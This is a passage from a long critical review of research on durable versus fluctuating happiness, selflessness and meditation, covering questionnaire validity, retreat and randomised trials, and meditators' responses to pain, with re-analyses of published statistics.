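| Five inner-peace ratings | 3 each (15 in total) | 6 each (30 in total) |
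| Total | 63 | 63 |
| Authentic–durable happiness | 4.85 | 4.85 |

People's ratings for the two groups of words are usually closer together than Marta's or Ines's. In the French samples, contentment averaged about 0.4 higher than inner peace, and the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.8 for the gap, so Marta's gap of 3 and Ines's of −1.9 would both be rare. But the theory is mainly about the difference between people like these two, which the total doesn't show.

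Marta's score also shows a problem with the scale's wording. Dambrun and colleagues say that a self-centred person who gets what she wants feels pleasure, joy and passing satisfaction. But "pleasure", "joy" and "satisfaction" are also three of the 13 items on the scale meant to measure durable happiness. Anyone whose life is full of the pleasures that are supposed to make happiness fluctuate will score well on those three items.

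The word "regular" in the scale should lead Marta to discount a good month. That may not be enough, because people answer on a single occasion and may judge their regular level by how they feel that week. Dambrun and colleagues note that replacing "regular" with "permanent" doesn't change the scale's statistical properties. If people were considering how long their happiness lasts, the stronger word should probably have made some difference. Other researchers have since used the scale for much shorter periods. In *Secure attachment may foster psychological momentum through building enduring happiness*, people who exercised regularly rated their pleasure and peace of mind over the past four weeks. In *From the attenuation of self-boundaries to inner peace*, participants used the same words, on a scale from 0% to 100%, to report how happy they had been in particular states of consciousness.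 The words work well for that, which suggests that they measure how much happiness a person has and not how long it lasts.

In Samanta's terms, the durable scale measures the baseline and the fluctuating scale measures the swing. A low score on the durable scale means a low level of happiness, but a low score on the fluctuating scale means only that the level is steady, and someone can be steadily miserable. A person who scored high on the durable scale and low on the fluctuating scale would be closest to the happiness that Dambrun and Ricard describe, but the 2012 paper scores the two scales separately.

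### How separate and how steady are the scores?

The two scores correlated at −0.48, so they share 23% of their variation. When Dambrun and colleagues put the items of both scales into one factor analysis, the statements about fluctuating happiness formed one group, the contentment words another and the inner-peace words a third. The researchers concluded that the two kinds of happiness are distinct.

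But people agree or disagree with sentences on the fluctuating happiness scale and rate single words from low to high on the durable one, so a tendency to agree raises only the fluctuating score. Dambrun and colleagues acknowledge that the different formats may have artificially reduced the correlation and helped the items fall into separate groups. Using one format for both scales would have settled the question. Dambrun kept the different formats in two later French samples, where the correlation was −0.50 in one and −0.27 in the other, so even its rough size is uncertain.

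The evidence that the scores are stable is better. When 172 people answered both scales again after three months, the test–retest correlation was 0.90 for durable happiness and 0.85 for fluctuating happiness, and the averages hardly changed. A fluctuating happiness score can be stable because a person who is moody in March is usually still moody in June. But a stable durable happiness score doesn't show that anyone's contentment is durable in the theory's sense, because most people's circumstances don't change much in three months. A proper test would compare scores before and after an event like Marta's redundancy, to see whether the people with the highest durable happiness scores lost the least.

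Monacis, Limone and colleagues translated both scales for *Measuring and Assessing Fluctuating and Authentic–Durable Happiness in Italian Samples* (2021) and got less stable scores. Among 138 young adults who answered twice, twelve weeks apart, the correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.71 for durable happiness and 0.63 for fluctuating happiness. The average fluctuating score also fell, from 4.43 to 4.04. The scale asks people how much their happiness swings, and a person who swings a lot should say so both times, so Monacis's group are wrong to take the fall as confirmation that fluctuating happiness swings. A more likely reason is the pandemic, which reached Italy while they were gathering data, between December 2019 and July 2020. The average durable score didn't change significantly, which is mildly encouraging, but an average can stay level while individual scores go up and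 down.

### Values and one saliva sample

Dambrun and colleagues first tested the theory by asking people about their values, and the results matched its predictions. People who cared more about achievement and power scored higher on fluctuating happiness but no higher on durable happiness. People who cared more about benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) scored higher on durable happiness and no lower on fluctuating happiness.

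The same pattern would also appear if the theory had cause and effect reversed. People whose lives are going well may find it easier to care about others, and people whose happiness is precarious may want success and power to secure it. Once the team controlled for the overlap between the two kinds of happiness, mindfulness and less brooding were associated with smaller swings in happiness but not with more contentment, a somewhat disappointing result for the many people with high hopes for mindfulness.

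The only measure that didn't rely on people's descriptions of themselves was the level of cortisol in their saliva, which rises with stress. In the last of the six samples, made up of psychology students, durable happiness correlated with cortisol at −0.22. Life satisfaction, general well-being and fluctuating happiness did not correlate significantly with it. Of the two parts of the durable happiness scale, only inner peace correlated significantly with cortisol.

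The paper reports the −0.22 correlation as significant at the 5% level. The first five samples had 657 people between them, so the last must have had 78 students, and with 78 people a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.223 to pass a two-sided test. At exactly −0.22 the *p*-value is about 0.053, so whether the result is significant depends on how the team rounded it. A one-sided test would be defensible, because the team had predicted the direction, and the result would pass it comfortably. But the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.42 to zero. The team also compared cortisol with at least six scores, which made a chance finding more likely. They measured each student's cortisol only once, though it varies greatly over the day. They chose hours when it varies least, and recommended repeating the study with several measurements. Overall, this is weak evidence that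 peaceful people have less of this stress hormone. Dambrun was too confident five years later when he called inner peace the only robust predictor of cortisol and suggested on that basis that selflessness might be good for health.

### Does inner peace add anything to contentment?

The contentment and inner-peace scores correlated at 0.74 in France, so the case for two scores depends on whether they predict different things. Dambrun and colleagues found that people with more inner peace reported less depression and distress than others who were equally contented, but that greater contentment was not linked to less depression among people with equal inner peace. Contentment was the better predictor of happiness and life satisfaction on existing questionnaires, which mostly ask about contentment. They concluded that psychologists had been overlooking the part of happiness that matters most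 for mental health.

Monacis and colleagues fitted a *bifactor* model to the Italian data. In this model, people's ratings of the inner-peace words reflect both contentment, as the general quality, and something specific to inner peace. *Hierarchical omega* is the share of the variation in a score that comes from one of these sources alone. The paper gives 0.055 for inner peace. If only about 6% of the variation in the inner-peace score were specific to inner peace, the score would add almost no information beyond contentment. Yet Monacis and colleagues say that the inner-peace words show "strong specificity".

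Neither conclusion fits the rest of their figures. For a subscale, the formula is

$$\omega_{HS}=\frac{\left(\sum\lambda_s\right)^2}{\left(\sum\lambda_g\right)^2+\left(\sum\lambda_s\right)^2+\sum\theta}$$

where $\lambda_g$ is how strongly each word reflects contentment, $\lambda_s$ how strongly it reflects what is specific to inner peace, and $\theta$ the variation that neither explains. The published loadings for the five words add up to 3.10 and 2.41, and the unexplained variation to 1.72, so

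$$\omega_{HS}=\frac{2.41^2}{3.10^2+2.41^2+1.72}\approx 0.34$$

The published 0.055 is very close to the share that inner peace contributes to a total of all 23 items on both scales. Nobody scores the scales that way, since the total would combine mood swings with serenity. In the inner-peace score itself, about a third of the variation is specific to inner peace, more than half reflects contentment, and the rest is error. That is enough to justify a separate score in research, but not to call the specificity strong.

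In the published loadings, "peace of mind" is the most distinctive of the five inner-peace words, although Monacis's group report that it behaved like a contentment word. In their sample of 488 people, mostly adolescents, durable happiness correlated with life satisfaction at 0.04, while its two parts correlated with life satisfaction at 0.61 and 0.63. Durable happiness is the average of those two parts, so it can't be almost unrelated to life satisfaction when both parts are closely related to it, and at least one of these figures is wrong.

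The correlations for the separate parts look more plausible, and they don't support the French finding. Among equally peaceful people, the more contented ones reported fewer negative emotions (−0.28 in one sample and −0.23 in the other). Among equally contented people, inner peace was not significantly related to negative emotions, but it was related to a stronger sense that life has meaning (0.30, against 0.03 for contentment). Monacis and colleagues didn't measure depression or distress, so this isn't a failed replication of the French study, and a person can have few negative emotions in a given month and still be at risk of depression. But when two scores overlap as much as these do, small differences in wording or sampling can determine which one appears to be the predictor. Testing whether inner peace protects mental health better than contentment would require a study that follows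 people over time and records who becomes depressed.

### Testing the chains

Dambrun's 2017 paper went further by measuring several steps of each chain. Its two studies, of 243 and 304 French adults, both used two questionnaires for each way of functioning.

| Step | Self-centred chain | Selfless chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of self | Solid and separate: not measured | Connected: pairs of circles, overlapping more or less, for oneself and other people |
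| Way of functioning | Egocentrism and materialism | Self-transcendence, together with the circles |
| Emotions (second study only) | Fifteen afflictive emotions | Emotional stability and a feeling of harmony; benevolence not measured |
| Happiness | Fluctuating scale | Durable scale |

Self-centred people reported more fluctuating happiness, with correlations of 0.36 in the first study and 0.22 in the second. Selfless people reported more durable happiness (0.36 and 0.48). Selflessness was unrelated to fluctuating happiness in both studies, and self-centredness was only weakly related to durable happiness once Dambrun controlled for selflessness. Both samples covered a wide range of ages.

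He also asked people how connected they felt to nature, using the same kind of circles. He left the answers out of the selflessness score in both studies because, he says, they were unrelated to self-transcendence. His own tables show correlations of 0.31 and 0.25 between the two, both highly significant. Connectedness to nature did not predict happiness, however (0.05 and 0.09). The published correlations imply that if he had included it, selflessness would have correlated with durable happiness at about 0.25 instead of 0.36 in the first study, and about 0.35 instead of 0.48 in the second, a drop of roughly a quarter to a third. The theory also doesn't explain why feeling connected to friends should make for lasting happiness but feeling connected to nature should not.

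Some of the remaining correlation may come from overlap in wording. One of the ten self-transcendence statements is "My peace of mind is not so easily upset as it used to be", and "peace of mind" is also an item on the durable scale. People who agree with the statement are already partly reporting the happiness that selflessness is supposed to cause. Shared wording can't explain the whole correlation, because the circles, which don't mention peace of mind, also correlated with durable happiness, at 0.23 and 0.34. The self-transcendence questionnaire also, oddly, asks people to compare themselves with five years ago. A woman who has been generous and calm since she was twenty could truthfully report no change and get a middling score, while someone who had recently become less selfish would score very high.

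The second study used *mediation analysis* to test the steps between self and happiness. This method multiplies the rise in afflictive emotions that goes with each extra point of self-centredness (*a*) by the rise in fluctuating happiness that goes with each extra point of afflictive emotions among equally self-centred people (*b*). The product, *a* × *b*, is the part of the association that runs through afflictive emotions. In total, each extra point of self-centredness went with about 0.36 more points of fluctuating happiness. Afflictive emotions accounted for 0.11 of this, emotional stability for another 0.11 and harmony for none, leaving 0.13 unexplained.

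Dambrun concluded that afflictive emotions "fully mediated" the relationship. His reason was that the confidence interval for afflictive emotions ran from 0.04 to 0.20, while the one for emotional stability ran from 0.00 to 0.23 and so included zero, and the unexplained part wasn't significant. But afflictive emotions accounted for less than a third of the total, and emotional stability accounted for just as much. A fairer summary is that self-centred people have less steady happiness partly because they are more often angry and jealous, and perhaps partly because they are more neurotic in general.

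The selfless chain did better. Each extra point of selflessness went with 0.69 more points of durable happiness, of which the feeling of harmony accounted for 0.25 and emotional stability for 0.16. The remaining 0.28 was significant, so something else must be involved. However, the harmony questionnaire comes close to measuring happiness itself. One of its 25 statements is "I feel a perfect harmony between my ideals and my current life", and the standard life satisfaction questionnaire has "In most ways my life is close to my ideal". People who agree with the first would very likely also report being contented. Emotional stability is neuroticism with the scoring reversed, so the worry about placid temperaments applies here too.

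Dambrun acknowledges that these results don't show which way the causes run. He tried to partly get around this by testing each chain in reverse. With fluctuating happiness as the cause and self-centredness as the effect, the indirect effect through afflictive emotions was 0.08, compared with 0.21 in the predicted order, and he counts this in the theory's favour. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because fluctuating happiness scores varied much more than self-centredness scores (the standard deviations were 1.30 and about 0.77). In standard deviations, both effects are about 0.13. The data fit equally well with the idea that people whose happiness is unsteady get angry and jealous, and become preoccupied with themselves as a result. For the selfless chain, the same conversion gives about 0.28 in the predicted order and 0.22 in reverse, which only slightly favours the predicted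 order.

An experiment would be better evidence than surveys, and Dambrun mentions one of his own, in which a body-scan meditation weakened people's sense of where their bodies end and made them happier. It also bears more directly on the theory, which starts with whether the self feels solid, something the 2017 studies did not measure.

### Selfless moments and steady lives

Questionnaires about a person's usual level of happiness depend on memory, and Dambrun, both alone and with colleagues, called for studies that ask people how they feel at the time. In *Selflessness and Happiness in Everyday Life*, Pellerin, Raufaste and Dambrun (2020) had 63 people fill in a short survey repeatedly during their daily lives. They expected people to feel happier when they felt more selfless, and expected a feeling of harmony to explain the link. PsyPost's *Selflessness and feeling in harmony with others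 coincides with greater happiness* (2021) reports that experiencing the self as interdependent was associated with more happiness, through a greater feeling of harmony with others.

This rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that people with a rosy view of their lives remember themselves as both kinder and happier than they were. Other explanations remain possible. If Marta answers the survey after a good lunch with an old friend, the lunch may have made her feel connected, in harmony and happy all at once. She also gives the three ratings within a minute of each other, so her mood affects all of them.

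The study also tested whether selfless moments are happy ones, a claim that a self-centred person could accept. The theory's more distinctive claim is about how much happiness swings over time, and repeated surveys are the natural way to test it. Suppose Marta rates her happiness at five points in a day as 8, 3, 9, 2 and 8 out of 10, and Ines rates hers as 6, 6, 5, 7 and 6. Both average 6, but the standard deviation is about 2.9 for Marta and 0.6 for Ines. A researcher could calculate each person's average and standard deviation over a few weeks and see whether selfless people have a higher average, smaller swings, or both. Samanta proposes much the same test for experienced meditators.

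Surveying people throughout a difficult period would be better still. The hospital merger would be suitable if someone had given the finance office the surveys before it was announced and continued for a year afterwards. If the theory is right, Ines's ratings should dip and soon recover, while Marta's should fall further and take longer to recover, even though both began with a durable happiness score of 4.85.

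## Does meditation training increase equanimity and well-being?

Buddhist teachers say that people can learn equanimity. Most of the questionnaire studies compare calm people with excitable ones, so they can't show whether training makes people calmer. Suppose Marta takes a mindfulness course after losing her job and feels calmer three months later. The course may have helped, but she may also have found another job, and people who sign up when they feel at their worst tend to feel better later anyway. Researchers therefore run *randomised trials*, in which chance decides who takes the course. The others may go on a *waiting list*, which allows for the passing of time, or take a different course with the same hours and company, called an *active control*. An active control is the harder test for meditation, because people often feel better just from going out once a week and having someone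 ask how they are.

### Hours of practice and a single session

People who meditate more report more equanimity. Juneau, Shankland and Dambrun (2020), in *Trait and State Equanimity*, studied 106 people who had taken mindfulness-based stress reduction, an eight-week course that teaches meditation without the religion. Those who practised for more hours scored higher on both parts of the EQUA-S equanimity scale, even-mindedness and hedonic independence. In a sample this size, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough for statistical significance, so the link may be weak. Equanimity could also lead people to meditate more, since calm people find it easier to sit still and are more likely to keep practising.

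The team also ran an experiment with 86 beginners, comparing a short mindfulness practice with an active control. Even-mindedness rose more during the session in the mindfulness group, but hedonic independence did not change significantly. Freedom from craving may take years to develop, unlike calm, as the early Buddhist texts would lead one to expect. Or the experiment may have given beginners little to crave. The study was small enough that it had only a modest chance of detecting an effect much smaller than half a standard deviation. Feeling calm at the end of a quiet session is a poor guide to how someone will react to bad news the following week.

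### Steady moods on a meditation app

Cearns and Clark (2023), in *The Effects of Dose, Practice Habits, and Objects of Focus*, followed 10,409 users of the meditation app Insight Timer through 289,630 sessions between May 2021 and August 2022. Cearns works for the app's research arm. Before a session, the app asked users "How are you today?" and offered five icons, from "terrible" to "great".

They inferred equanimity from these ratings by taking the standard deviation of each user's last five moods, reversing it so that steadier moods scored higher, and rescaling it to run from 1 to 5. They also checked this score against the even-mindedness half of the EQUA-S in users who had filled it in. Steadiness rose with the number of sessions, fastest over the first fifty, and rose most in people who meditated four to seven days a week.

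The gain was small. According to the paper, the score rose by 0.0006 for every five sessions, so 290 sessions would add about 0.035 points, compared with a standard deviation of 0.48 between users. If the figure is per session, which would fit the paper's other estimates better, the gain is about 0.17 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

A steady mood is also not the same as equanimity. A depressed man who taps "bad" five times has a standard deviation of zero and gets the highest possible equanimity score, while someone who taps "good", "good", "okay", "good" and "great" scores lower. Cearns and Clark adjusted for each user's average mood over the same five sessions, which guards against happy users looking steady because their ratings cluster at the top of the scale. But the adjustment can't distinguish someone who is calmly okay from someone who no longer feels much and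 taps "okay" out of habit. Someone with equanimity could also tap "great" on the day of a promotion and "bad" on the day of a redundancy, and the app would record a loss of equanimity.

Some evidence suggests that meditation doesn't dull people's emotions. *Intensive meditation training influences emotional responses to suffering* studied people's faces as they watched film scenes of human suffering, before and after training. After training, the meditators were more likely than the controls to look sad, and less often looked angry, contemptuous or disgusted. If practice had numbed them, they should have shown less of all these emotions. This fits Ricard's sukha better than it fits the calm of the arahant. However, these people had trained intensively, whereas the average session on the app lasted about eleven minutes, so the finding may not apply to app users.

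Cearns and Clark had no comparison group of people who rated their moods without meditating. The median user completed 19 sessions, and only 365 of the 2,084 who completed their first 30 reached 150. People tend to give up a practice that isn't helping them, so the gains at session 290 come from users whom meditation suited, or whose lives were going well enough for them to continue.

### Retreats

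*Psychological Effects of a 1-Month Meditation Retreat on Experienced Meditators* reports that over a month of silent practice, retreatants' average score on the Nonattachment Scale, which runs from 30 to 180, rose from 122.6 to 136.3. The average also rose from 120.5 to 128.4 in a comparison group of experienced meditators who kept up their usual practice, a gain more than half as large. Perhaps people score higher when they rate the same thirty statements a second time and know what the researchers are interested in.

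The published effect sizes obscure this. They are 1.02 for the retreatants and 1.11 for the controls, even though the controls gained less. The researchers must have divided each gain by something much smaller than the spread of the scores, probably the spread of the gains. The retreat's advantage is about 5.7 points, or 0.28 of the standard deviation of scores at the start. It was statistically significant (*p* = 0.019), but the study did not randomly assign people to the retreat.

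The Shamatha Project, a more ambitious test, followed 60 experienced meditators, according to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*. They lived for three months at a retreat centre in Colorado, where they learned to hold their attention on one object, such as the breath. Their teacher was Alan Wallace, who had helped to write the 2005 account of sukha. According to *Intensive training induces longitudinal changes in meditation state-related EEG oscillatory activity*, they practised alone for five to six hours a day, met as a group twice a day and saw Wallace privately once a week. They also cultivated loving-kindness, compassion, joy and equanimity, the four attitudes that Buddhaghosa described.

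One group went on retreat in the spring of 2007 while the others waited. According to *Shifting Baselines*, the waiting group carried on with their daily lives, flew to Colorado for the same tests, and did the same retreat that autumn. *Enhanced response inhibition during intensive meditation training* (2011) combined questionnaires on mindfulness, empathy, personality, depression, anxiety, well-being and several other things into a single score for "adaptive functioning". The score rose in the first group but not in the waiting group, whose score rose later, during their own retreat. Both groups still had their gains about five months later.

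The gain appeared twice, each time when people were on retreat, so it is hard to doubt that the retreat caused it. It is less certain that meditation caused it, since the retreatants also spent three months in the mountains away from their jobs. *Is a meditation retreat the better vacation?* compared Buddhist retreats with ordinary holidays, a design that would help to separate the two explanations. The single score is also a problem, because none of the questionnaires listed for it measures equanimity or non-attachment directly. They do measure neuroticism, and low neuroticism overlaps heavily with even-mindedness, but a rise in the score could mean that people became calmer, kinder or just more outgoing.

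Aichele, Sahdra and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation training and enduring changes in psychological functioning*, followed 67 adults for seven years after the three-month training, using 16 measures, and observed general improvements related to training. This is the longest follow-up of the studies here, but because the waiting-list group also went on retreat, there was no untrained group for comparison over the seven years.

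People who go on retreats are also a self-selected group. *A week-long meditation retreat decouples behavioral measures* studied volunteers who had already registered for a retreat with Wallace and paid between $600 and $1,095 for it. A waiting list of similar volunteers makes for a fair comparison, because both groups wanted to go. But the result applies to people who want to go on a retreat, and may not apply to employees whose manager has signed them up.

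### Eighteen months of meditation or English

*An 18-month meditation training selectively improves psychological well-being in older adults* (Schlosser, Klimecki and colleagues, 2023) analyses the most careful test, a French trial called Age-Well. The trial randomly assigned 137 healthy retired people aged 65 to 84, none of them regular meditators, to eighteen months of meditation, eighteen months of English lessons or no course. The meditators met for two hours a week, practised at home for at least twenty minutes a day and spent one day on retreat. They focused on mindfulness for nine months, then on loving-kindness and compassion for nine. The English lessons had the same format and hours. Nearly everyone stayed, and the analysis includes 134 people.

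The team measured well-being in three ways. Psychologist Carol Ryff's Psychological Well-being Scale has 42 statements on topics such as purpose in life, self-acceptance and relations with others. The World Health Organization's questionnaire has six questions on psychological quality of life. The third measure was a global score, the average of scores for awareness, connection (empathy and kindness) and insight, which the team assembled from existing questionnaires to match a theory of what meditation trains. The table shows how much more the meditators' scores rose than those of the other groups, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

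| | Compared with English lessons | Compared with no course |
|---|---|---|
| Global score | 0.54 (0.26 to 0.82) | 0.54 (0.26 to 0.82) |
| Awareness | 0.41 (0.13 to 0.69) | 0.58 (0.29 to 0.86) |
| Connection | 0.30 (0.04 to 0.56) | 0.22 (−0.04 to 0.48) |
| Insight | 0.31 (0.04 to 0.58) | 0.22 (−0.05 to 0.49) |
| Psychological quality of life | 0.36 (0.02 to 0.69) | 0.34 (0.01 to 0.68) |
| Psychological Well-being Scale | −0.10 (−0.37 to 0.18) | −0.11 (−0.38 to 0.17) |

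The meditators' advantage over people taking English lessons was 0.54 on the global score but averaged 0.34 on its three parts. The global figure is larger mostly because an average of three loosely related scores varies less from person to person than any one of them does, and the advantage is measured in units of that smaller spread. Some of the advantage also comes from the English learners getting worse: on connection, they fell by 0.26, while the meditators hardly changed (0.04). Meditation may have protected the meditators from a decline, but they rated themselves about as kind as when they started.

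The trial's closest measure of equanimity is a short set of statements about letting thoughts and feelings pass without reacting, which Schlosser's team included in the insight score. The meditators' average rose from 9.2 to 10.5, while the English learners' fell from 9.7 to 9.3 and that of the people with no course fell from 10.3 to 10.0. The meditators' advantage over either group was about 0.7 of a standard deviation at baseline, the most encouraging figure in the trial. But they started lowest, and unusually low scores tend to rise on a second test, so some of the gain may not be due to the training. They finished only half a point above the people who took no course.

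The results for ordinary well-being are disappointing. The meditators did slightly worse than both other groups on Ryff's scale, though not significantly. Their advantage in quality of life had *p*-values of 0.037 and 0.045, above the 0.025 threshold the team had set because it was testing more than one outcome. Schlosser and colleagues suggest that existing questionnaires may not capture the kinds of well-being that long practice can bring, such as the jhānas. That may be right, but few people who take a weekly class reach the jhānas, and if the training had improved their lives, it should have had some effect on their sense of purpose or their relations with others. In an earlier trial with older people at heightened risk of dementia, an eight-week mindfulness course did better than a course on managing one's health only on connection, and no well-being score rose in either group.

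### Practices that examine the self

Perhaps these courses taught the wrong kind of practice, since Buddhist claims about the self suggest that examining it might do more than training attention. Lamas-Morales, García-Rubio and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Deconstructive Meditative Practices in Improving Mental Health and Well-being*, reviewed 18 studies of practices that examine the self, with 2,457 participants. They searched for Tibetan, Zen and Sufi methods too, but every study they found was of Vipassanā, a Theravāda practice of observing how experiences arise and pass, or its Western offshoot, Insight Meditation.

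Sixteen of the 18 studies reported a significant improvement in at least one measure of mental health or well-being, a standard that is easier to meet when a study has several measures. Only four studies were randomised, and three had no comparison group. Some of the comparison groups were poorly matched. In a study from Oman, the meditators were 40 years old on average, while the comparison group were university students with an average age of 20. For an American study of retreats, the review lists 101 dropouts and a sample of 195. The studies' measures differed too much for Lamas-Morales and colleagues to combine the results into one estimate.

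The four randomised trials in the review found less benefit than the other studies. Two Thai trials, each with about 45 people in treatment for drug or alcohol problems, found that a five-day course made no significant difference to depression. Another compared ten psychiatric nurses with sixteen others and found gains in emotional intelligence. The fourth, with Thai students, found lower anxiety than in a group that had no course, with effect sizes from 0.41 to 0.72. The review's largest effect on stress, 1.09, came from a study of 36 Australians on a ten-day course, which had no control group.

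Non-attachment appears in only one of the 18 studies, the one-month retreat. The review gives the retreatants' gain as 1.10, but the study reports 1.02 for the retreatants and 1.11 for the controls. The error is small, but readers of the review would not learn that the controls improved so much.

### Expectation and the teacher's vocabulary

Participants know they are meditating, so expectation is a threat to all these trials. The English lessons in Age-Well controlled for company and homework, but few people expect English lessons to make them serene. At the start, the team asked participants how much they expected the course to improve their well-being. Those who expected more did not consistently gain more, which is reassuring. But neither did those who practised more, or those who had responded well in their own and their teachers' judgement. Either the questionnaires missed changes that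 this last group had noticed in themselves, or the group was mistaken about them.

Courses also teach people the language of the questionnaires. In Age-Well, one of the biggest rises was in listening to the body, which the meditators had practiced for many hours. Their scores on that measure rose from 2.3 to 3.2. In the Thai students' trial, students who took a course on Buddhist principles scored about 1.7 standard deviations higher afterward on a questionnaire about insight into those principles. Some of these people may have changed deeply, but others may have learned to answer as if they had.

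If that were the full explanation, though, mindfulness scores should rise the most. In Age-Well, the total score on the most widely used mindfulness questionnaire did not rise significantly over eighteen months. Perhaps the meditators judged themselves more strictly because they were observing themselves more closely.

Meditation might also raise some scores by making people think better of themselves, since someone who has worked hard to become calm may be proud of it. Age-Well offers a little evidence against this. Self-acceptance rose among the people learning English (by 0.24 of a standard deviation) but not among the meditators. This result may be due to chance, because the team made many such comparisons without correcting for their number.

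### Harms

People who meditate for hours may find their own thoughts frightening, and Schlosser and colleagues note that difficult experiences are common in beginners. They recorded adverse events in general but had no detailed measure of difficulties caused by meditation, so they couldn't tell whether such difficulties explained why the meditators' connection scores dipped in the first nine months. Lamas-Morales and colleagues recorded how many people dropped out of each study but did not set out to review adverse effects, so someone who left a silent retreat because she couldn't stop shaking would be counted only as a dropout.

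*Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* found no significant difference in reported adverse effects between participants who took mindfulness training and those who took a control training (*p* = 0.13). That is some reassurance, but the groups had only 42 and 40 people. If four of the controls had reported an adverse effect, twelve of the meditators would have had to report one for the difference to be significant. A trial of this size can miss a risk more than twice that of the control group, and is unlikely to detect a rare but serious one. It also studied ordinary volunteers, so its results don't show the risk for someone with a history of psychosis on a ten-day retreat. Estimating the rate of adverse effects would require trials several times larger that asked everyone, including dropouts, the same detailed questions.

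### Practice without the precepts

Mei, Li and Phuchomsri (2026), in *From Buddhist meditation to psychological well-being*, argue that researchers have been testing something different from what Buddhists practise, though they don't call secular mindfulness worthless. They suggest that the same exercise may have different effects when it comes with moral precepts, an explanation of suffering, a community, a regular routine and a teacher who corrects mistakes. A teacher may also help prevent harm by noticing when a student's detachment is turning into dissociation.

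They distinguish between a person's belief in a thought and the thought's influence on what she does, either of which practice can weaken. After losing her job, Marta might stop believing that she is worthless and still cross the road to avoid her old colleagues. On this view, seeing a thought as only a thought is not enough for non-attachment, which also requires the thought to stop governing her behaviour. Few of the questionnaires make this distinction.

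Suppose that, while Marta still ran the finance office, her hospital had offered two lunchtime courses with the same breathing exercise. One promises better concentration. The other teaches the five precepts, and the teacher asks what has happened between Marta and the junior colleague with the cheaper supplier. Mei's team would expect the courses to have different effects even if her attention improved equally in both. After the first, for example, she might use her better concentration to seek credit for the savings.

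The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no data, and its three worked examples are invented. Mei and colleagues say it would count against them if attention, calm, non-attachment and compassion each helped separately, and by the same amount in any setting, because the ethical surroundings would then not be changing how the practice works. The study that compared adverse effects gives their worry some support. It found that mindfulness training weakened people's preference for outcomes that are good for the environment. The training also raised their mindfulness scores without improving their mood. We don't know whether moral teaching would have prevented the change in preferences.

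Researchers have mostly compared courses that keep the Buddhist teaching with waiting lists. Oswal, Jagtap and Dasarwar (2026), in *Effect of ānāpāna meditation on attention and mental well-being*, studied a programme in Indian schools that presents moral conduct as the foundation of breath meditation. A class of 44 pupils practised for ten minutes every school day, while another class of 45 waited for a term. Halfway through the year, the first class had gained more in adjustment with self (*d* = 0.43). The school chose the classes, and Oswal works for the institute that runs the programme with the state government. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Awareness Training Program (ATP)* (2019) concerns a course for 122 working adults in Hong Kong that follows a Mahāyāna scripture and aims to teach non-attachment. The trial was randomised but also used a waiting list for comparison. Neither design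 can separate the effect of the precepts or the scripture from that of the meditation, the teacher and the group. To isolate the effect of the ethics, a trial would have to give two groups the same exercise and teach the ethics to only one of them.

According to Korecki, Winston and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for project FIERCE*, nobody has yet tested all four attitudes to living beings together in a randomised trial. They are assigning 90 stressed American physicians to a six-week online course or a waiting list, and expect results in early 2027. Besides giving questionnaires, they will measure inflammation in blood samples, which a wish to please the teacher is less likely to affect. The course spends a single hour on equanimity, in the fifth week, and teaches joy in the sixth, whereas Buddhaghosa put equanimity last.

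## Pain, reward and absorption in experienced meditators

Researchers can check people's reports of their own calm with blood tests, or by giving them mild pain or a reward and observing how they respond. The early discourses and the decoupling model both predict that a feeling can stay pleasant or unpleasant while the person's reaction to it changes. Researchers have looked for this mostly in people with thousands of hours of practice. Any effect should be largest in them, but they may have been unusual before they started.

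### Intensity and unpleasantness

Pain researchers often ask people to rate both the intensity of pain, meaning how strong it is, and its unpleasantness, meaning how much it bothers them. Two people can report equally intense pain but differ in how unpleasant they find it.

*Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (2010) compared how long-term meditators and novices responded to painful heat on their skin. In one practice, they concentrated on a cross, away from the heat. In the other, open monitoring, they observed the heat and everything else they felt without judging it. During open monitoring, the long-term meditators found the heat less unpleasant than the novices did, but no less intense. Concentrating on the cross made no significant difference, so distraction doesn't explain the result. Open monitoring is close to Nyanaponika's instruction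 to watch a feeling until it ends.

*Altered anterior insula activation during anticipation and experience of painful stimuli* (2013) reports the same split between the ratings. It compared novices with experts who had practised for more than 10,000 hours. Each group had 14 people, according to *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, and the heat on their wrists reached 49°C. Before the heat, the experts had less activity than the novices in brain regions that include the amygdala, which is active in fear. During the heat, they had more activity in regions that pick out whatever needs attention, and their responses faded faster with repetition. In the Center for Healthy Minds' *Meditation Expertise Changes Experience of Pain*, Lutz, one of the researchers, says the experts were less anxious about the heat to come. He says the goal is to "change your relationship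 to the pain, rather than changing the experience itself".

Brain activity is hard to interpret on its own, however. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* summarises an experiment by Brown (2010) in which more activity at the front of the brain before a painful stimulus was associated with less unpleasantness in meditators but more in other people. The samples are also small. Experts with more hours of practice had less activity in one region before the heat (*r* = −0.63), but with only 14 experts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to −0.87.

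*Can You Feel the Burn?*, an editorial in a psychiatry journal, discusses a larger study that compared 30 long-term meditators with 115 people who had never meditated. The meditators rated painful heat as less unpleasant (*d* = 1.05) and, to a smaller degree, less intense (*d* = 0.54). If the standard deviation of the ratings was three points on the 20-point scale, the meditators' ratings were about 3.2 points lower for unpleasantness and 1.6 points lower for intensity. An experiment with 14 people in each group would detect a difference of *d* = 0.54 only about one time in four, so the experts in 2013 may have felt less intense pain that the experiment failed to detect.

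The most experienced group in these studies, 27 Tibetan Buddhists tested by Zorn and colleagues, had practised for an average of 41,357 hours according to *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, the equivalent of eight hours a day for fourteen years. They too reported less unpleasantness than novices but similar intensity when the pain was prolonged. When it was brief, they reported lower intensity as well. *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* reports that people who were better at stepping back from their thoughts found the pain less unpleasant but no less intense, among both novices and meditators. This is good evidence for the theory because it connects unpleasantness to how people relate to their experience and not just to their hours of practice. But the meditators also had lower scores for worry, anxiety and depression, and people who rarely worry may find it easier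 to step back from a thought.

### A trial with brain signatures

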